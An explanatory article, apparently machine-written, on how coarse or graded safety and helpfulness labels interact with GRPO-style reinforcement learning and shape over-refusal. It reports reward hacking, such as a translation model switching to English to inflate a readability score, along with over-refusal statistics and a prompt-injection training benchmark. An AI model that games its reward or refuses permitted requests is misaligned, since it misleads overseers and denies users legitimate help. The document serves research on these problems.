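# How the Granularity of Safety and Helpfulness Labels Shapes What Language Models Learn to Trade Off

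## What are labels of different granularity, and which tradeoff do they affect?

Label granularity is how finely people, or other models, grade a language model's answers. A score from 0 to 100 records more about an answer than a label of safe or unsafe. Developers train chat models on several kinds of labels at once, often with different granularity, such as pass or fail for safety and a scale for helpfulness. Granularity affects the tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Training a model to make fewer mistakes of one kind can lead it to make more of the other.

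### How a judgment changes a model

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually fine-tune it to imitate example answers before applying reinforcement learning. In *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) explain that imitation copies the behaviour in a dataset, while reinforcement learning lets a system try things out and adjust to a reward, a number that measures how well it did. The system being trained is called the policy. For a chat model, the policy is the language model itself, viewed as a set of probabilities over the answers it might give to a prompt.

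No rules determine the reward for an answer to a medical question as they do for a move in a board game, so developers collect judgments of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The judgments can be scores or pairwise preferences, where the judge only picks the better of two answers. They can come from people or from another language model, and Yu and colleagues cover both sources. For safety, developers can also use a guard model, a classifier that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. When there are several objectives, each answer has several scores, and the simplest way to combine them into one reward is a weighted sum.

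One common algorithm for the next step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, say eight, and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward. What remains is the answer's advantage: positive if the answer beat the average, negative if it fell short. The update then makes the above-average answers more probable and the below-average ones less so. (The standard version also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, so it matters how much each score varies.)

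This means that an answer's reward matters only relative to the other rewards in its group. An answer with a reward of 0.9 becomes less likely if the other seven got 1.0. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. This state is called saturation, and a pass-or-fail safety score reaches it as soon as every answer passes, even if some answers are much safer than others.

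Training raises the policy's score, which is only a proxy for what the developers wanted. Gaming, or reward hacking, is raising that score without the improvement it was meant to measure. For example, if a guard model tends to pass any answer that opens with a stern warning, the policy can learn to write stern warnings and leave the dangerous part unchanged.

### Four senses of "fine"

Granularity can mean at least four things, and an experiment may change one of them or several together.

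The most obvious kind of granularity is the number of levels in the score. Yu and colleagues contrast two ways of rewarding a system that has to reach a goal. One gives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the system learns slowly because it gets no reward for partial progress. The other bases the reward on the remaining distance to the goal, so every step closer increases it. The finer reward works there because the designer can define that distance. It is much less clear how to define the distance between a slightly unsafe answer and a safe one.

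A judge can also split one judgment into many criteria, as in a rubric, which lists criteria and their weights. Each criterion may be pass or fail, so a label can be fine in its number of criteria but coarse in its number of levels.

Labels also differ in how much text each one covers, which can be a word, a sentence, an answer or a whole conversation. In the long-conversation tests in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic counts a conversation as appropriate only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. On suicide and self-harm, the model responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single risky messages, but behaved appropriately in only 60% of conversations (give or take 14 points). Some of that gap must come from difficulty, since a simulated user pursues a set of tactics over many turns. But a label that covers twenty replies is also easier to fail than a label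 that covers one, because a single bad reply is enough.

Finally, a label can apply to the prompt or to the answer. A prompt label marks a request as one to answer or refuse before the model responds. If the label instead applies to what the model wrote, a careful reply to a worrying question can be marked acceptable.

### Why safety so often gets two values

Helpfulness has obvious degrees. An answer can fix half of a bug, or explain a tax rule correctly but leave out the deadline. Safety has degrees too, but there are practical reasons to ignore them. Usage policies are mostly prohibitions, and a filter must either block a reply or let it through.

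Another reason to merge labels is to increase agreement between judges. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited a range of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Two language models acted as judges and classified each response as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Most of the analysis merged refusal and safe compliance into a single "safe" category, because the judges then agreed much more often on borderline responses.

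Even with only two categories, the judges still disagreed about harm. Their estimates of how often models refused harmless prompts correlated at 0.990, but their estimates of how often models produced harmful content correlated at only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, one judge found a harmful rate of 0.11% and the other found 1.12%, about ten times as high. The disagreements clustered on answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety preface. One of the researchers reread 50 disputed cases and reports agreeing with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. That is impossible if the judges had given different labels in all 50, so this check does not really settle who was right. With a binary label, somebody still has to decide where "unsafe" begins, and the label doesn't record how close the call was. The merged category also gives a curt refusal and a careful,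 useful answer the same label.

Anthropic labels harm strictly in some of its own tests. Its new test suite on influence operations counts partial assistance toward a harmful outcome as harmful, even when the model doesn't complete the request. Developers may train on finer labels than these test labels.

### Measuring over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model could answer safely, or needlessly watering down the answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a routine programming question about how to kill a Python process. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Meta's Llama-2 refused such a question on the grounds that it could not help harm any living being, "including a Python process".

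XSTest is a benchmark of 250 hand-written safe prompts that look dangerous, along with matching prompts that are dangerous. OR-Bench is a much larger collection of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Llama-3-8B refused one that asks for help creating a website for debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech.

Al Hasan and Biswas compute two rates. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts to which it gives unsafe content. They count 21 models, though their full results list 22. Some of the more telling ones, in percent:

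| Model | OR-Bench: over-refusal | OR-Bench: harmful compliance | XSTest: over-refusal | XSTest: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 | 1.56 | 8.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 | 4.22 | 0.00 |
| Teuken-7B | 4.62 | 8.95 | 11.11 | 1.33 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 | 0.00 | 12.44 |

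A model's over-refusal rate depends so much on the benchmark that it means little unless the benchmark is named. Airavata refused two in five of the harmless prompts on OR-Bench and hardly any on XSTest, while Teuken did worse on XSTest. The rate also leaves out half of the definition above, because it doesn't count watered-down answers.

The two rates were essentially uncorrelated across the models (−0.032). Airavata refused often and still complied with many harmful requests, while the Qwen-2.5 models did well on both. So a model that refuses more is not necessarily safer, and a developer does not have to accept a lot of one failure to avoid the other. But the models come from different companies and were trained on different data, so the correlation does not show what happens when one developer trains a given model more heavily for safety.

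Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals as the target answers. As training went on, the models refused more toxic prompts but also more prompts that only looked toxic. By the end, the two larger models rejected over 90% of toxic prompts, and rejections of the toxic-looking ones had passed 20%. They attribute this to the way a training step on one prompt also changes the model's behaviour on other prompts, roughly in proportion to how similar the model's gradients are for the two. Gradients for toxic and toxic-looking prompts stayed very similar throughout training, so training the models to refuse toxic prompts also increased refusals of toxic-looking ones.

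That experiment used only imitation of refusals, with no reward or helpfulness score. Over-refusal can therefore arise without a mismatch between a coarse score and a fine one. To attribute it to pass-or-fail rewards, a study would first have to rule out imitation, which is a simpler cause.

The models in the audit are old by late-2026 standards, and current ones over-refuse far less on their developers' own tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), refused none of the harmless prompts in a set covering 16 policy areas and seven languages, and responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful ones. On Anthropic's chat site, where a system prompt with safety instructions applies, the rate of harmless responses to harmful prompts rose to 99.53% and over-refusal rose to 0.34%. Both rates also rose for Claude Opus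 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. The tradeoff is therefore still visible within a single model, but in each of these models harmlessness rose by between two and five percentage points while over-refusal rose by less than one.

Those numbers make the product look slightly better than it is, because Anthropic ran the tests without the separate classifiers that surround the model in use, which can also over-block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update after which the system switched to a weaker model about 85% less often in response to biology questions. The change mostly helped people with everyday health and educational questions.

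Security work is harder to get right because the same task can serve an attacker or a defender. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, working as an agent, helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, but also refused malicious requests least often. Claude Sonnet 5 had moved the other way. On cyber-related coding tests, Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more.

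### Four answers to one request

A dual-use request has both legitimate and harmful uses, and the asker's intent is unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (August 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person may be preparing for the Fourth of July or building a bomb.

Four hypothetical answers to such a request each have an invented helpfulness score h and safety score s, both from 0 to 1. Answer A explains everything, including what a bomb-maker would need. Answer B is detailed and mostly careful but includes one detail it should have left out. Answer C safely explains only the general principles. Answer D is a bare refusal.

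Answers like B occur in practice. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes refused a request about illegal drugs but then gave related details. In one case, it declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make an injection safer. Many of these responses actively discouraged drug use, but Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading still flagged them.

The table shows the sum of h and s with equal weight, first using the graded safety score, then a binary label under which B fails, and then one under which B passes.

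| Answer | h | s | Total, graded safety | Total, B fails | Total, B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full and unsafe | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B: detailed, minor lapse | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| C: safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| D: bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With graded safety, C scores slightly higher than B, and both are above the group average of 1.3, so GRPO would make both more likely. If the binary label for B is "unsafe", B scores lowest, below even the fully unsafe A, because A and B then have the same label and A is more helpful. If the label is "safe", B scores highest and its safety lapse doesn't lower its score.

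The bare refusal (D) does not have the highest score in any column, because the helpfulness score puts C above it. But the policy may not produce an answer like C. If it writes only A, B and D, B scores highest with the graded score (1.5), while the refusal scores highest with the strict binary label (1.1, against 1.0 and 0.8). Whether a coarse label leads to over-refusal may therefore depend on which answers the model can already write.

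The hypothesis being tested is that pairing a coarse safety label with a fine-grained helpfulness score biases what the model learns. A strict safety threshold would bias it towards refusal, and a lenient one towards answers that barely count as safe.

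## How does the spread of each score decide which objective wins?

GRPO learns only from differences in score between answers to the same prompt. If a developer adds a safety score to a helpfulness score, whichever score varies more across those answers affects the update more. That spread depends partly on the labels. A pass-or-fail safety score varies a lot when half the answers pass and hardly at all when nearly all of them do, so its influence changes during training even if the developer keeps the weights on the two scores fixed.

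### The variance formula

Suppose each answer gets K scores and the developer adds them up to a total, R. The answer's advantage is

A = (R − group mean of R) / (group standard deviation of R)

The standard deviation (SD, written σ) measures how far the totals typically lie from their average, and its square is the variance. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived how closely the advantage follows each score in the sum. They measure this by correlation, which is 1 if the advantage rises and falls exactly with the score, 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if the advantage tends to fall as the score rises. For score i, the theorem is

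correlation of Rᵢ with A = (σᵢ² + covariances of Rᵢ with the other scores) / (σ × σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation (SD) of score i and σ is the SD of the total. The covariance of two scores is their correlation multiplied by both SDs, so it is negative if answers that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

Subtracting a mean and dividing by a positive number don't change a correlation, so the advantage has the same correlation with Rᵢ as the total does. The covariance of Rᵢ with the total is the variance of Rᵢ plus its covariances with the other scores. Dividing by the SDs of Rᵢ and the total gives the formula. If the scores are uncorrelated, the formula simplifies to σᵢ/σ.

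The theorem assumes infinitely many answers per prompt. For a real group of eight or sixteen answers, the same formula holds with that group's SDs and covariances. The formula reflects an objective's importance only through its weight, since multiplying a score by 2 doubles its SD.

### A pass-or-fail score next to a graded one

If a judge labels a share p of answers safe, a score of 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe has variance p(1 − p). This variance peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are safe and falls to zero when all of them are. The table applies the formula to this safety score and a graded helpfulness score that has an SD of 0.2 and is uncorrelated with safety. The values are illustrative calculations, not measurements or figures from *MO-GRPO*.

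| Share of safe answers | SD of safety score | Correlation of advantage with safety | Correlation of advantage with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.99 |

The two scores have equal spread when about 96% of answers are safe. The advantage mostly follows safety before that point and mostly follows helpfulness after it.

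GRPO still penalizes unsafe answers in the case shown in the last row. The correlations are averages over very many answers, but real groups are small. With 16 answers per prompt and 99.9% of them safe, about 98% of groups contain no unsafe answer, and safety contributes nothing to the advantage in those groups. But in a group with exactly one unsafe answer, the safety score has an SD of 0.24 and its correlation with the advantage rises to 0.77. If that answer is of average helpfulness, it receives a heavy penalty, with an advantage of about −3.0. The penalty for a clear failure therefore survives saturation, although it rarely applies, but any pressure to make passing answers safer disappears.

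If all the answers in a group pass the safety check, a larger weight on safety cannot restore the pressure toward safety, because it multiplies a difference of zero between their scores. The weight on helpfulness stops mattering too. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which now comes only from helpfulness, so a helpfulness weight of 0.01 gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this effect in language-model agents that earned a small extra reward at each step for predicting what they would observe next. Where the extra reward supplied most of the spread in a group, its coefficient cancelled out. Changing the coefficient over a tenfold range made no difference, and training collapsed every time.

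### When the update pushes against safety

So far the two scores were uncorrelated and on similar scales. But reward models often give raw scores with no fixed range, and the unsafe answer to a harmful request may well be more helpful. Suppose the helpfulness score has an SD of 1.0, 90% of answers are safe (so the safety score has an SD of 0.3), and the correlation between the two scores is −0.5. The covariance is −0.5 × 0.3 × 1.0 = −0.15, so the numerator of the formula for safety is 0.09 − 0.15 = −0.06. The total has an SD of 0.89, and the formula gives about −0.22. On average, the update makes unsafe answers more likely, even though the reward includes a safety score.

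With these numbers, unsafe answers must score an average of 1.67 points higher on helpfulness than safe ones, but they lose only one point for safety. The combined score favors unsafe answers on average whenever the helpfulness gap is larger than that one point, regardless of how many answers are safe. Multiplying the safety score by anything above 1.67 would make the combined score favor safe answers, but the developer would have to know the gap, which can change as the model learns.

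### A translation score that rewarded English

The experiments on these mechanisms mostly use scores for readability, format, length and correctness, so they test the arithmetic but not its effect on refusals. None of them varies how finely a judge labels safety.

The clearest failure occurred when Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese using two automatic scores, one for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in English instead, which scored 0.99 on the readability formula. Across the test set, the model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

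Translation into Chinese went the same way. Before training, 14.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese. After GRPO it was 68.7%, and with a separately normalised version of the algorithm only 5.6%. The spreads fit the theorem: the Chinese readability score had an SD more than ten times that of the accuracy score. On literary texts the SDs were 1.03 and 0.076, which in the formula would give correlations of 0.997 and 0.07 if the scores were uncorrelated. (Those SDs compare different texts, not several translations of one sentence, so they are only a rough guide to the spread within a group.)

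Besides the difference in spread, the readability score itself was faulty, because it gave high marks to text in the wrong language. When the researchers added a large penalty for output that was not Chinese, the model trained with plain GRPO produced such output only 1.2% of the time. A judge model then preferred its translations to the untrained model's in 71.5% of cases, compared with 74.0% with separate normalising. Fixing the score therefore accounted for most of the improvement. Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, showed no clear hacking on the Japanese task even under plain GRPO.

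### Normalising each score separately

*MO-GRPO* addresses this by subtracting the mean and dividing by the SD for each score separately before adding the scores together. Every score then has an SD of 1 within the group, whatever its original scale. A second theorem shows that each of K uncorrelated scores has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two scores. In the conflict example above, both correlations would be 0.5, so the average push against safety disappears. With two equally weighted scores, neither correlation can be negative.

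*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, takes the same step for a different reason. In its example, two answers each get two pass-or-fail scores, and the first answer fails both tests. If the second passes one test, the totals are 0 and 1; if it passes both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 either way, so the model gets no stronger a signal for passing two tests than for passing one. Normalising each score separately and then adding the results gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. GDPO then rescales the summed advantages across the whole batch of prompts, to keep their size stable as developers add more scores. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) uses GDPO to train a safety judge on three pass-or-fail criteria for a similar reason, which is that a single total can't distinguish answers that get different criteria right.

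The example in *GDPO* closest to the safety tradeoff is wrong. Three answers get (1, 1, 0) on one score and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO learns nothing. The paper expects GDPO to give non-zero advantages, but each answer's second score is 1 minus its first, so the normalised values cancel exactly. Neither method learns anything when both labels are binary with equal weight and every answer in the group is either a safe refusal or a helpful, unsafe reply.

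Normalising each score separately does help if a few answers pass both tests. Suppose seven of eight answers are safe and four are helpful, including the unsafe one. GRPO gives the unsafe helpful answer and a safe unhelpful one the same advantage, −0.77, because both have a total of 1. After separate normalising, and before any rescaling across the batch, the safe one gets −0.62 and the unsafe one −1.65, because failing a test lowers an answer's advantage more when fewer answers fail it.

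### A format score that disappeared

The tool-calling experiment in *GDPO* comes closest to a coarse label next to a fine one. The model had to call software tools in a prescribed format. A format score was 0 or 1, while a correctness score ran from −3 to 3 and gave partial credit for the right tool, parameter names and values. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 4,000 examples for 100 steps and averaged five runs. The smaller model's results, in percent:

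| Training | Correct format | Tool-calling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 30.2 |
| GRPO without dividing by the SD | 0 | 29.3 |
| GDPO | 80.7 | 32.8 |

GDPO improved both correctness and format, so it didn't improve format by making correctness worse. The gains were small, however, and for the 3-billion-parameter model, format improved by only 0.6 points.

The zero is surprising because Ichihara and colleagues prove that the correlation formula is the same for versions of GRPO that leave out the division by the SD. Dividing every advantage in a group by the same number doesn't change the balance between scores within that group, but it does change how much one prompt counts relative to another. A likely explanation for the zero is that, on some prompts, all four answers get the same correctness score and differ only in format. Dividing by the SD makes that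 difference count as much as a larger difference on another prompt. Without the division, a one-point difference in format has little weight next to prompts where correctness differs by several points. Liu and colleagues attribute the zero to unstable training more generally, and they didn't run a test that would separate the two explanations.

### What separate normalising costs

Developers do not always want objectives to have equal influence. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style. Of the four answers to the firework question, only A (full and unsafe) and B (detailed, with one lapse) fail under the strict binary label. Summing the scores puts A below the group average. Normalising them separately stretches the helpfulness scores more than the safety scores, because helpfulness had the smaller spread. A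 then gets +1.12 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, so it ends up slightly above average and training makes it more likely. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains caregiver agents on five scores, describes the same weakness in GDPO, where an interaction with a safety violation can still get a positive total if its other scores are high enough.

Late in training the problem reverses. If one answer out of 16 gets an unsafe verdict, its normalised safety score is −√15, or about −3.9, while each of the other 15 gets about +0.26. (Software that computes the SD with a divisor of 15 instead of 16 gives −3.75.) The verdict lowers the answer's combined score as much as a 3.9 SD drop in helpfulness would. With summed scores, the equivalent drop would be 0.9 SD if the helpfulness SD were 1.0 and 4.7 SD if it were 0.2, so separate normalising can also reduce the penalty.

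The same is true when the verdict is wrong. If every answer were safe and the judge flagged 1% of them at random, about 15% of groups of 16 would contain at least one false alarm, and in most of those groups the update would strongly discourage a single acceptable answer. Random mistakes would largely average out, but if they clustered on, say, detailed answers about chemistry, the model could learn to avoid detail.

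A graded safety score almost always varies within a group of answers, even if the answers are equally safe and the judge's scores only fluctuate between, say, 0.97 and 0.99. Normalising safety and helpfulness separately gives those fluctuations the same influence as a real difference in helpfulness. A binary score varies within a group only when the answers receive different verdicts.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each score as true quality plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation helps if most of the spread reflects real differences in quality, but hurts if the scores are noisy and close together. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on graded scores from a reward model, leaving out the division raised its win rate on a standard chat benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%. It made little difference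 on mathematics, where the label was a reliable right or wrong. *RAGEN-2* (2026) similarly proves that the minimum noise in a prompt's update grows in inverse proportion to the variance of its rewards.

Graded rewards keep the SD away from zero only if the scores spread out. Graded scores that bunch together near the top can have a much smaller SD than binary scores with one failure in the group. This condition qualifies an argument for graded labels in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), which compares rewards for making models unlearn things. The paper argues that binary rewards become unstable when they cluster at one end, because the SD approaches zero, and that graded rewards prevent this.

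A developer can avoid part of this problem by fixing the scale in advance. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each score's mean and SD once, on an older set of translations, and used those constants throughout training. The model did not hack the readability score, and the results were only slightly worse than with normalising in every group. With a fixed SD, a rare verdict doesn't carry a larger penalty as failures become rarer. But the constants have to suit the data, and the researchers found that means and SDs differed between kinds of text.

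### The easy objective goes first

Normalising each score separately also doesn't correct for one objective being easier than another. In the mathematics experiments in *GDPO*, one score was 1 for a correct answer and the other was 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Writing less is easier than solving harder problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while its correctness dropped. Both labels were binary, so granularity can't explain this result.

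After that, the length score had little spread left and correctness recovered, faster under GDPO than under GRPO. From about step 400, GRPO's correctness declined again and its longest answers got longer, while GDPO's kept getting shorter. The difference in length may be because GDPO gives a rare overlong answer a very low score. If only one answer in a group of 16 was overlong, its normalised length score was near −3.9. The model solved 29.8% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The share of overlong answers fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO.

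Liu and colleagues tried giving the easy objective, length, less weight in a 7-billion-parameter model while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by only 0.4 and 0.2 points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points under GDPO. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. A smaller weight weakens the incentive to write short answers, but the model still learns to shorten them as long as doing so is easy.

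Changing the reward itself worked better. In the conditioned version, an answer earned the length point only if it was also correct, so the model could no longer collect points for being brief and wrong. This makes the two scores overlap, which adds a positive covariance to the formula and ties the advantage more closely to correctness. AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent:

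| Length reward | Training | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | – | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| Independent | GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| Independent | GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Conditioned on correctness | GRPO | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| Conditioned on correctness | GDPO | 57.7 | 12.3 |

Only conditioning combined with GDPO beat the untrained model's accuracy, but it also produced more overlong answers. On MATH, an easier benchmark, conditioning left GDPO's accuracy unchanged at 93.9% and lowered GRPO's slightly. After conditioning, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as expected. The equivalent for a chat model would be to count helpfulness only when an answer is safe. This is one of several gates and constraints that developers use instead of simply adding the scores.

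### Discounting what the model has already learned

When scores are normalised separately, a nearly saturated score still takes up a full share of the update in every group where it varies at all. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) trained an image classifier with a separately normalised format score. They give early saturation as a reason to normalise separately, because a saturated format score dominates the total. However, a saturated score adds the same constant to every answer, so subtracting the mean removes it. Their method still raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 points over GRPO, so something else must explain the gain.

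Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* that normalising each score separately does not solve saturation. Their method multiplies each normalised score by (1 − s)^γ, where s is how close the batch average is to the maximum and γ sets the strength of the discount. On mathematics with two or three objectives, it improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5%. Each configuration had one training run, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

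This is sensible for format or length, but it could be dangerous for safety, where a 2% rate of unsafe answers leaves little room for improvement on the scale but can still be the most important thing to fix. If 98% of answers in the batch are safe, average helpfulness is 0.6 out of 1, and γ is 1, their formula gives safety a weight of 0.02 and helpfulness a weight of 0.4. A single unsafe answer among 16 has a normalised safety score of −3.9, which the discount reduces to −0.08. If its helpfulness is one SD above average, that adds 0.4, and training makes the unsafe answer more likely. Wang and colleagues prove that such reversals occur once γ passes a threshold, which is about 0.45 in this example. They also note that nothing in the method requires the model to keep what it has already learned.

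In *GD²PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a different method, for cases where an answer's positive advantage on one score and negative advantage on another can cancel. The strict form of the method drops every answer whose normalised scores have opposite signs, while a milder form drops an answer only if most of the signal cancels. They report better results than GRPO and GDPO on tool calling and on a task that combines helpfulness and safety, but these results compare algorithms, not labels.

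In the firework example, the strict form of the filter drops all four answers when the safety label is strict and binary, because each answer is above average on one score and below average on the other. With the graded label, the filter keeps only B, whose safety score of 0.7 is just above the group average of 0.675. Training would then reinforce B, despite its lapse, and ignore the safe partial answer. Four invented answers prove little about training on thousands of prompts, but dual-use requests are where the two scores tend to conflict.

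### Correlation in place of spread

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the summed scores in the numerator and changes only what GRPO divides by. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances and covariances of its parts, so one score on a large scale can determine nearly all of that variance. In the paper's example with three scores, the largest accounts for 91% of the total variance. CorrGRPO replaces every covariance with the corresponding correlation, so each score that varies within the group counts equally in the denominator.

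The researchers show that within one group, every CorrGRPO advantage is the GRPO advantage times the same positive number. A high-variance score therefore still dominates the ranking of answers, and the English-for-Japanese problem would remain. CorrGRPO changes only the weight of each prompt. If all the answers are safe and helpfulness differs only a little, GRPO scales those small differences up to the size of large ones. CorrGRPO leaves them small, which should limit the noise from prompts where there is little left to learn.

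One of its three tests resembles safety training. Agents had to complete a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. The reward was the sum of two binary scores, one for completing the task and one for not carrying out the attacker's goal. An agent can earn the second point by doing nothing, much as a chat model can earn a safety point by refusing.

On a benchmark not used for training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model completed 64.75% of attack-free tasks before training, 30.00% after GRPO and 59.75% after CorrGRPO. On another, attacks succeeded 13.5% of the time after GRPO and 6.2% after CorrGRPO. The drop in completed tasks under GRPO looks like over-caution, but it didn't occur in the other two models tested. One completed more tasks after GRPO than before, and the other completed the same number. Both scores were binary in every run, so the experiment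 can't show whether a graded security score would have prevented the drop.

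## Does a safe-or-unsafe reward cause over-refusal?

A pass-or-fail safety reward gives a bare refusal and a careful, useful answer the same top score. When both appear in one GRPO group, they get the same advantage, so the reward doesn't train the model to favor the useful one. That alone would not change the balance between them. The reward pushes a model towards refusing only if refusals pass more reliably than careful answers. They usually do, because a refusal contains almost nothing that a guard model could flag as unsafe.

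In a hypothetical group of eight responses, four are refusals, which always pass, and four are careful answers, each with a 90% chance of passing. In about two-thirds of such groups, everything passes and the model learns nothing. If one careful answer fails, each refusal gets an advantage of +0.38, while the careful answers average −0.38 (the three that passed get +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65). Over many prompts, refusals become more common, even though the labels never rate a refusal above a safe answer.

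A graded safety score doesn't fix this. If the judge gives every refusal 1.0 and every careful answer 0.9, the average gap is the same as with the binary score, but it appears in every group. GRPO divides by the standard deviation (0.05), so each refusal gets +1 and each careful answer gets −1. The graded score could push the model towards refusal faster than the binary one. Neither score measures usefulness, which was the only difference between the safe partial answer and the bare refusal in the firework example.

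### The Qwen3Guard experiment

The most dramatic case of a pass-or-fail reward producing refusals is in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, on verdicts from its own guard model, Qwen3Guard. The first reward used nothing else:

guard-only reward = 1 if the guard model labels both the reasoning and the final answer "safe", and 0 otherwise

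Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label, which counted as a failure here. The second reward, the hybrid, added a helpfulness score h from a separate reward model:

- the lower of −10 and h, if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
- the lower of −5 and h, if the answer is a refusal
- h in all other cases

The training prompts were all harmful and came from WildJailbreak, which includes both plain and disguised harmful requests. Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the team dropped every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, to ensure a learning signal. That left 13,700 samples for training with step-by-step reasoning ("thinking" mode) and 6,700 without. The training algorithm was GSPO, a close relative of GRPO.

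The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. To avoid grading the model with the guard it had trained against, the team used two other judges of safety: Qwen3-235B, a much larger chat model, and a guard model called WildGuard, which also identified refusals. Arena-Hard is a separate benchmark of difficult general requests, scored by how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference. Results in percent:

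| Mode and training | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, before | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 |
| Non-thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 |
| Non-thinking, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| Thinking, before | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 |
| Thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 |
| Thinking, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 |

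About nine in ten of the test prompts were harmful, so most of the refusals behind the 96.6% refusal rate were not over-refusals. The Qwen team doesn't give a separate figure for the benign prompts. If the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model must have refused at least about 135 of the 210 benign ones (64%), even if it refused every harmful one. In thinking mode, the minimum is about half of the benign prompts. If the rate covers only the harmful prompts, it doesn't measure over-refusal.

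Arena-Hard gives some idea of how far the refusals spread. A model that refused everything would have lost nearly every comparison, but this one's score only fell from 9.5% to 8.5%. That drop of about a tenth could mean that the model refused one in ten of these requests, or that it refused none and wrote slightly worse answers. Its score on AIME competition problems didn't fall (19.1% before, 19.5% after). Any over-refusal the guard-only reward caused was mostly on prompts that looked like the training prompts.

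The hybrid run used pass-or-fail verdicts from the same guard model, yet its refusal rate fell below the untrained model's, so binary safety labels don't necessarily make a model refuse more. The hybrid run also paired a coarse safety label with a fine helpfulness score, the mismatch that is supposed to cause over-refusal. It still refused far less than the guard-only run, which had no helpfulness score.

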